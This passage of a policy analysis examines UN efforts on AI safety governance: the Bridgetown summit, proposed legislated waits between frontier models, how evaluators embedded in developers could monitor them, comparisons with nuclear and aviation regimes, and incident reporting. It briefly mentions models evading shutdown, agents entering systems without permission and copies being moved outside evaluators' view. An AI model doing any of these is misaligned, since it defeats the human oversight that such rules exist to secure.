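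States have authorised a kind of negotiated outcome, the "common understandings", but have not specified its format. The Assembly could adopt the result as a resolution. If the co-chairs insist on consensus, the United States can keep the text weak. If they allow a vote, the text can be stronger, but the United States, which has the most influence over frontier developers, will probably vote against it. The first co-chairs reported that views differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, so a short text with one usable form attached is a more realistic aim than a long declaration.

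Technical staff are harder to find. Camelli and de Mooij want a small secretariat to coordinate meetings and handle documents, and would leave the science to the Scientific Panel. They expect the Panel to validate safety data, define evaluation protocols and recommend benchmarks, but its mandate is to summarise existing research without prescribing anything. So under their plan, nobody at the UN would have the job of writing tests. The quickest solution would be to borrow specialists from national AI institutes.

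Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI led the Geneva discussions on safe AI. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they ask for a trust fund like the one that supports the climate panel. Theirs would mainly pay for poorer governments, researchers and civil society groups to take part. The Secretary-General can open a trust fund without a vote, whereas permanent posts need money from the UN's regular budget and a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly. The G77 could reach that majority alone, but the United States is due to pay 22% of that budget and could refuse.

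Bogantes Zamora and Finlay also want developers to publish their safety protocols and to sell new systems only after independent testers have checked them against agreed thresholds. Only national governments and the EU can require this by law, but the Assembly could ask them to share the information their regulators collect, and the Paris Call's public repository could supply more. Their request for a formal channel between the Panel and the Dialogue would be simpler to meet. The co-chairs could invite Panel members to each consultation and ask states to reply to the findings in writing.

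None of these remedies would let states check whether others were keeping their promises. The Assembly could create a system of peer review without a treaty, as it did for human rights in 2006. Under the Universal Periodic Review, governments question each UN member about its human rights record every four to five years. Every member took part in the first round. In an AI version, governments could ask each member the same questions about how it supervises its AI developers. This would be cheap, but it would check only governments' accounts of what they do, not the models themselves. A government could also stay away, as the United States did from its scheduled human rights review in November 2025.

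### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres himself tried to create a common safety framework a few weeks before leaving office. On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The Scientific Panel held its second in-person meeting alongside the summit.

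At the close, Guterres called on states to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. A UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026) gives the intended contents:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for every country to put these into practice

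Guterres wanted states to finish the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That deadline would fall in November 2027, two months after the review of the Global Digital Compact and in the same month as the G20 summit where Britain hopes to agree its Manchester Compact. Diplomats could easily end up negotiating three versions of the same text.

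Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described the framework as neither a treaty nor regulation. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes him as saying that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. This is hard to reconcile with independent oversight of advanced models. Barbados will need its own testers if each country oversees the models it uses, while an international body would need someone to give it access to companies in California and Hangzhou. The outline doesn't specify which arrangement Guterres meant, and this is the question states are most likely to disagree on.

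The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and many companies already use it. Borrowing heavily from this framework in a UN text may help a little, because Washington would find it harder to describe the text as foreign regulation.

Others have asked for more than Guterres has proposed. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a treaty that would set out common goals on benefits, risks and legitimate decision-making, with separate protocols for the most urgent problems, including public safety and security. Governments took this approach to protect the ozone layer, agreeing a general convention in 1985 and specific limits two years later. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, also puts the UN at the centre of a safety framework. Guterres's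 proposal is more likely than a treaty to win broad agreement, mainly because it would require less of states.

The replies in Bridgetown were friendly, and many governments talked about their own priorities. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. By then 32 states and the European Commission had signed that call. The United Arab Emirates' minister stressed languages, culture and heritage, as WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports. The organisers expected a senior diplomat from the United States and experts from China, but their attendance would hardly amount to endorsement.

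In a video message, Macron made the toughest suggestion, that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted something similar for small states. She agreed that a frontier developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a developer's models in an emergency, as a condition of sale.

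A kill switch would work for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but not for one that people have downloaded, or for an AI agent attacking from abroad. Cutting off a model could also do damage if a hospital or bank depended on it, so a government would need a backup before it could safely use the switch. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has little bargaining power with a company like OpenAI. Caribbean states could get better terms by buying together, and a standard contract clause endorsed by the Global Dialogue might help them.

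The summit had no negotiated outcome. Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but the Bridgetown Call to Action mainly asked governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Although the summit was about safety, its clearest agreement was on capacity-building, as it had been at the Geneva meeting.

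### A new Secretary-General

Guterres said he would advise his successor to pay particular attention to keeping AI under control, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The successor takes office in January 2027 and can ignore the advice. The risk framework is more vulnerable than the Dialogue to being ignored, because it is still only a proposal from a departing official. It could lapse unless a group of states takes it over.

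The new Secretary-General will also decide how hard the UN's digital office works on the Dialogue, whether to keep asking for a fund, and whom to propose for the Scientific Panel when the current terms end. Guterres could annoy Washington in his last months with little risk to himself. His successor will need American help with the UN's finances, and can't get a second term if a permanent member of the Security Council objects, as the United States did to Boutros Boutros-Ghali in 1996. A cautious successor might therefore prefer training programmes to talks on frontier models. But one with better relations with Washington might get more American cooperation than Guterres did.

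### A test case: making developers wait

Limits on frontier AI would require much more than a framework that countries can adapt as they like. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), contains one of the most specific proposals for a limit. It outlines possible legislation under which a frontier developer that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

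According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the rule would cover only frontier companies, exempt safety work, and let a qualified agency extend the wait. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human participation. Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait, which Amodei calls an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he said the period could grow over time.

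Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that AI would need six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach a critical level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to about 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. The real delay would be shorter because researchers and older models would keep working during each wait.

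Others reject a limited wait. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, calls for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and says he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to impose one. On the other side, Mediafax lists Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among industry leaders who want fast development to continue.

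Amodei wrote mainly about what a national law should do. If states wanted the same wait in every country, they would need something at each of the five steps on the scale.

| Step | What an international wait would need | What a UN body could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Regular estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, and how long good safety tests take | A yearly assessment and briefs from the Scientific Panel, if companies share data |
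| Regular discussion | Talks between the governments that have frontier developers, with a way for others to ask questions | A place for the questions; the detailed talks would probably happen elsewhere |
| Common commitments | One definition of who must wait, when the wait starts and what a company may do meanwhile | Help with drafting, and wider endorsement |
| Monitoring | Evaluators inside each developer, with access to records of what the new model did | A public register of national reports, but no inspectors |
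| Consequences for breach | Penalties at home, and agreed responses from other countries | Public criticism; the Security Council could impose sanctions, but the United States and China can veto them |

The first problem would be how to define and measure "much stronger". A developer could stay below any fixed threshold by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

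The starting date is just as hard to define. Anthropic counts its 14 days from the end of training, but developers often keep adjusting a model for months after the main training run. A company could declare the training finished and keep improving the model while the 14 days passed, or use an unfinished version before the count had started. An international rule would have to cover unfinished versions and restart the count after a large improvement.

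The exemption for safety research may be the hardest to police. A method that helps a model check its own reasoning can make it safer and also better at designing the next model. An evaluator would have to judge what each project was for, and companies would have a strong incentive to label as much of their work as they could as safety research.

Someone has to see a company's records to learn whether a model is designing its successor or answering customers' questions, because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show this. Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in frontier companies with access like an employee's, as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and Anthropic has begun to let such evaluators in. The evaluators would need to see which models worked on which projects, and to check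 that nobody had moved a copy of a model to computers outside their view.

Bank supervisors answer to a national authority with legal powers, but no such authority exists across borders. The United States is very unlikely to let Chinese evaluators inspect Anthropic, or China to let American evaluators inspect DeepSeek. Each government could instead certify its own companies and send the others a summary. But rivals would have reason to doubt certificates from a government that wanted its own companies to win. Evaluators from countries without frontier developers could make the certificates more believable, if both governments trusted them with commercial secrets.

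Amodei wants coordination with China, but he also wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports and limit China's remote access to data centres. Both could be sensible policies, but together they give China a reason to suspect that a joint delay is meant to preserve an American lead.

A breach would also be over quickly. By the time evaluators had proved that a company had skipped a 60-day wait, its next model might already be in training. A forum that meets in May could not respond in time, so governments would have to agree on the response in advance. Amodei would let regulators block training or internal use of a dangerous model, which would be fast enough. Abroad, Macron's condition on market access could cost a company a lot of money. The most obvious response between governments is to stop waiting because the other side has stopped, but that punishment would make everyone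 less safe.

### Inspectors, airlines and banks

Supporters of a stronger international body often point to the bodies that deal with nuclear inspection, civil aviation or banking. Each of these worked under particular conditions, and AI meets only some of those conditions.

| Body | What it does | What made it work | Where AI differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | Inspects nuclear sites and counts nuclear material | Both superpowers wanted to stop the spread of bombs; inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium | The leading states would have to accept inspection themselves, and software is easy to copy |
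| International Civil Aviation Organization, 1947 | Sets flight standards and audits how governments supervise safety | Airlines need permission to land abroad, so countries can turn unsafe ones away | A downloaded model needs no permission, and a company can use a model internally without selling it |
| Financial Stability Board, 2009 | Coordinates financial regulators and reviews their work | Members had suffered the same crisis, and had regulators with power over banks | Few governments have a regulator with similar powers over AI |

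Inspections of frontier AI would be most needed in the countries that lead in the technology, unlike the nuclear inspections to which they are often compared. The International Atomic Energy Agency's full inspections apply mainly to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept much lighter checks. The leading AI countries would be giving up secrecy as well as allowing inspectors in. The nuclear bargain also offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology in return for promising not to build weapons.

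The agency decides how often to check a state's nuclear material partly by how fast the state could turn it into a bomb. For the most dangerous material, it aims to detect a diversion within about a month. AI inspectors would need a similar rule, based on how quickly a company could use a forbidden model to train another. They would also need a way to look for undeclared activity. Nuclear inspectors missed much of Iraq's secret programme before 1991 because they mostly visited the sites Iraq had listed, and in 1997 the agency's members approved an additional agreement that gave inspectors wider access.

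Aviation offers a better guide for AI products. The aviation body cannot ground an airline, but it can publish what its auditors find, and the United States and the European Union can refuse landing to airlines from countries with poor safety oversight. Macron and Mottley were asking for similar conditions on market access for AI. This could work for systems that companies sell to hospitals, schools and governments. It would help much less with Amodei's wait, which concerns what a company does with a model before any customer sees it.

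The Financial Stability Board is the easiest of the three to copy, because it has no treaty and its members carry out the rules at home. Its 24 member countries and territories include the United States and China. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay recount that its chair, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England, has already warned the G20 that many financial institutions depend on the same few AI models and cloud companies, so the harm from one exploited weakness could spread quickly. The G20 would be the most natural body to create a similar board for frontier AI. The UN could publish that board's work and let non-member countries question it.

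Governments created the first two of these bodies by treaty, and finance already had regulators and an earlier coordinating forum. None of the bodies began as an open discussion of everything in its field. If states want an AI inspection agency, they will have to make a separate political decision to create one, as Finland and Norway suggest.

### Narrow first agreements

Child safety is the obvious candidate for a first agreement. The Center on International Cooperation noted that it stood out among the themes in the first co-chairs' summary, and every UN member except the United States has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Guterres's AI Child Safety Pledge, which has rules on testing, sexual images and children in distress, doesn't need a vote because companies would sign it. Governments could give it some force by refusing to buy school AI systems from companies that hadn't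 signed.

Parts of the pledge would be fairly easy to check. A tester can pose as a distressed 12-year-old and see whether a chatbot offers help from a real person. Testing whether a model will produce sexual images of children is harder because creating such images is a crime in many countries, even when the purpose is to stop them. Governments would need to give a few authorised testers legal protection. The pledge also would not cover people who remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

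An agreement on child safety would be worth having for its own sake, and it would give regulators practice with independent tests. But regulators would learn little from it about loss of control, because child-safety testers examine products, while the most serious risks from frontier AI may appear inside a laboratory before a model is released.

Incident reporting would do more for frontier safety, and it has an encouraging precedent. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public until after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires them to notify other countries of nuclear accidents that could affect them. It took effect that October, and the Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined. States accepted the duty quickly because it was narrow and the disaster had just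 shown how dangerous silence could be. By contrast, only the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI warnings by December 2026, months after OpenAI's security breach.

For AI, states would need to agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to require a report, how soon to report it, who receives the report, and how much the recipient may publish. Serious incidents might include an agent entering a system without permission or a model evading an attempt to shut it down. The first report should reach affected governments within hours or days, and a longer account could follow. The first report would often have to stay confidential, because describing a software flaw publicly before it was fixed would help attackers.

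Guterres also wants countries to learn from near misses, which are probably more numerous than serious incidents and much easier to hide. To encourage reporting, American aviation lets pilots and other staff report mistakes confidentially to NASA instead of to the regulator. The regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations reported this way. A UN office could collect similar reports about AI if companies trusted it with secrets. It would need better computer security than most UN offices have, and a few people who could tell a dangerous failure from an ordinary bug.

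The Assembly could recommend a common incident form, and the second Dialogue could endorse one as part of its common understandings. Governments would still have to make companies fill it in. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay suggest basing a common safety baseline on existing texts, including the OECD's principles, the G7 code, the promises companies made in Seoul and UNESCO's Recommendation. They also want a small group of countries to test whether different rules can work together by running joint "sandboxes", as financial regulators already do. A trial of the incident form could start the same way, with ten willing countries and a few invented incidents, before all 193 member states had agreed on one.

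### Money as a reason to join

Gill told journalists that rich countries have 500 teams to respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Many governments that signed an agreement on AI incidents would therefore have nobody to investigate an incident. The agreement would have to include help building that capacity, not just offer it as a reward for joining.

The ozone treaty shows how money can persuade countries to join an agreement. China and India were unwilling to give up cheap chemicals on terms that rich countries had set after using those chemicals for decades. In 1990, the treaty's members agreed to create a fund to cover the extra costs of compliance in developing countries. It started at $160 million over three years and would rise to $240 million if China and India both joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

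Guterres's proposed Global Fund for AI would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power without requiring recipients to promise anything about safety in return. In Geneva, Guterres said that private investors had put half a trillion dollars into AI infrastructure in the previous year, and he called public spending on AI capacity for developing countries a rounding error by comparison. The comparison is fair, but it gives donors little reason to pay.

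A fund with a safety task might attract more money. It could pay for a response team in each country that adopts the common incident form, or for people to test AI systems in their own languages. A brief on capacity-building, which the Scientific Panel published the day before the Bridgetown summit, found that models perform much worse, and can be less safe, in many languages from Africa and the Caribbean. Local testers would find failures that developers in California miss, so the rich countries and companies that paid into the fund would also benefit.

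The summit's participants also proposed regional pools of specialised chips, to give every country a basic amount of computing power. Developing countries might value these pools more than training, and could use them to run safety tests. But chips are expensive and go out of date quickly, and a pool without trained staff would mostly go unused.

Safety conditions would annoy some governments. Those that distrust rules written by rich countries may see the conditions as more such rules, so these governments should help write them. The conditions should also be easy enough for a poor country to meet, such as naming a contact who can be reached at night and filing reports in the agreed format.

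A fund could not persuade the United States and China, whose signatures matter most, to sign an agreement. They don't need UN money to train their officials, and no plausible fund could compensate them for slowing their leading companies. But a fund could bring a hundred or more countries into a common system for reporting incidents and testing products, which would give foreign developers a commercial reason to use that system too.
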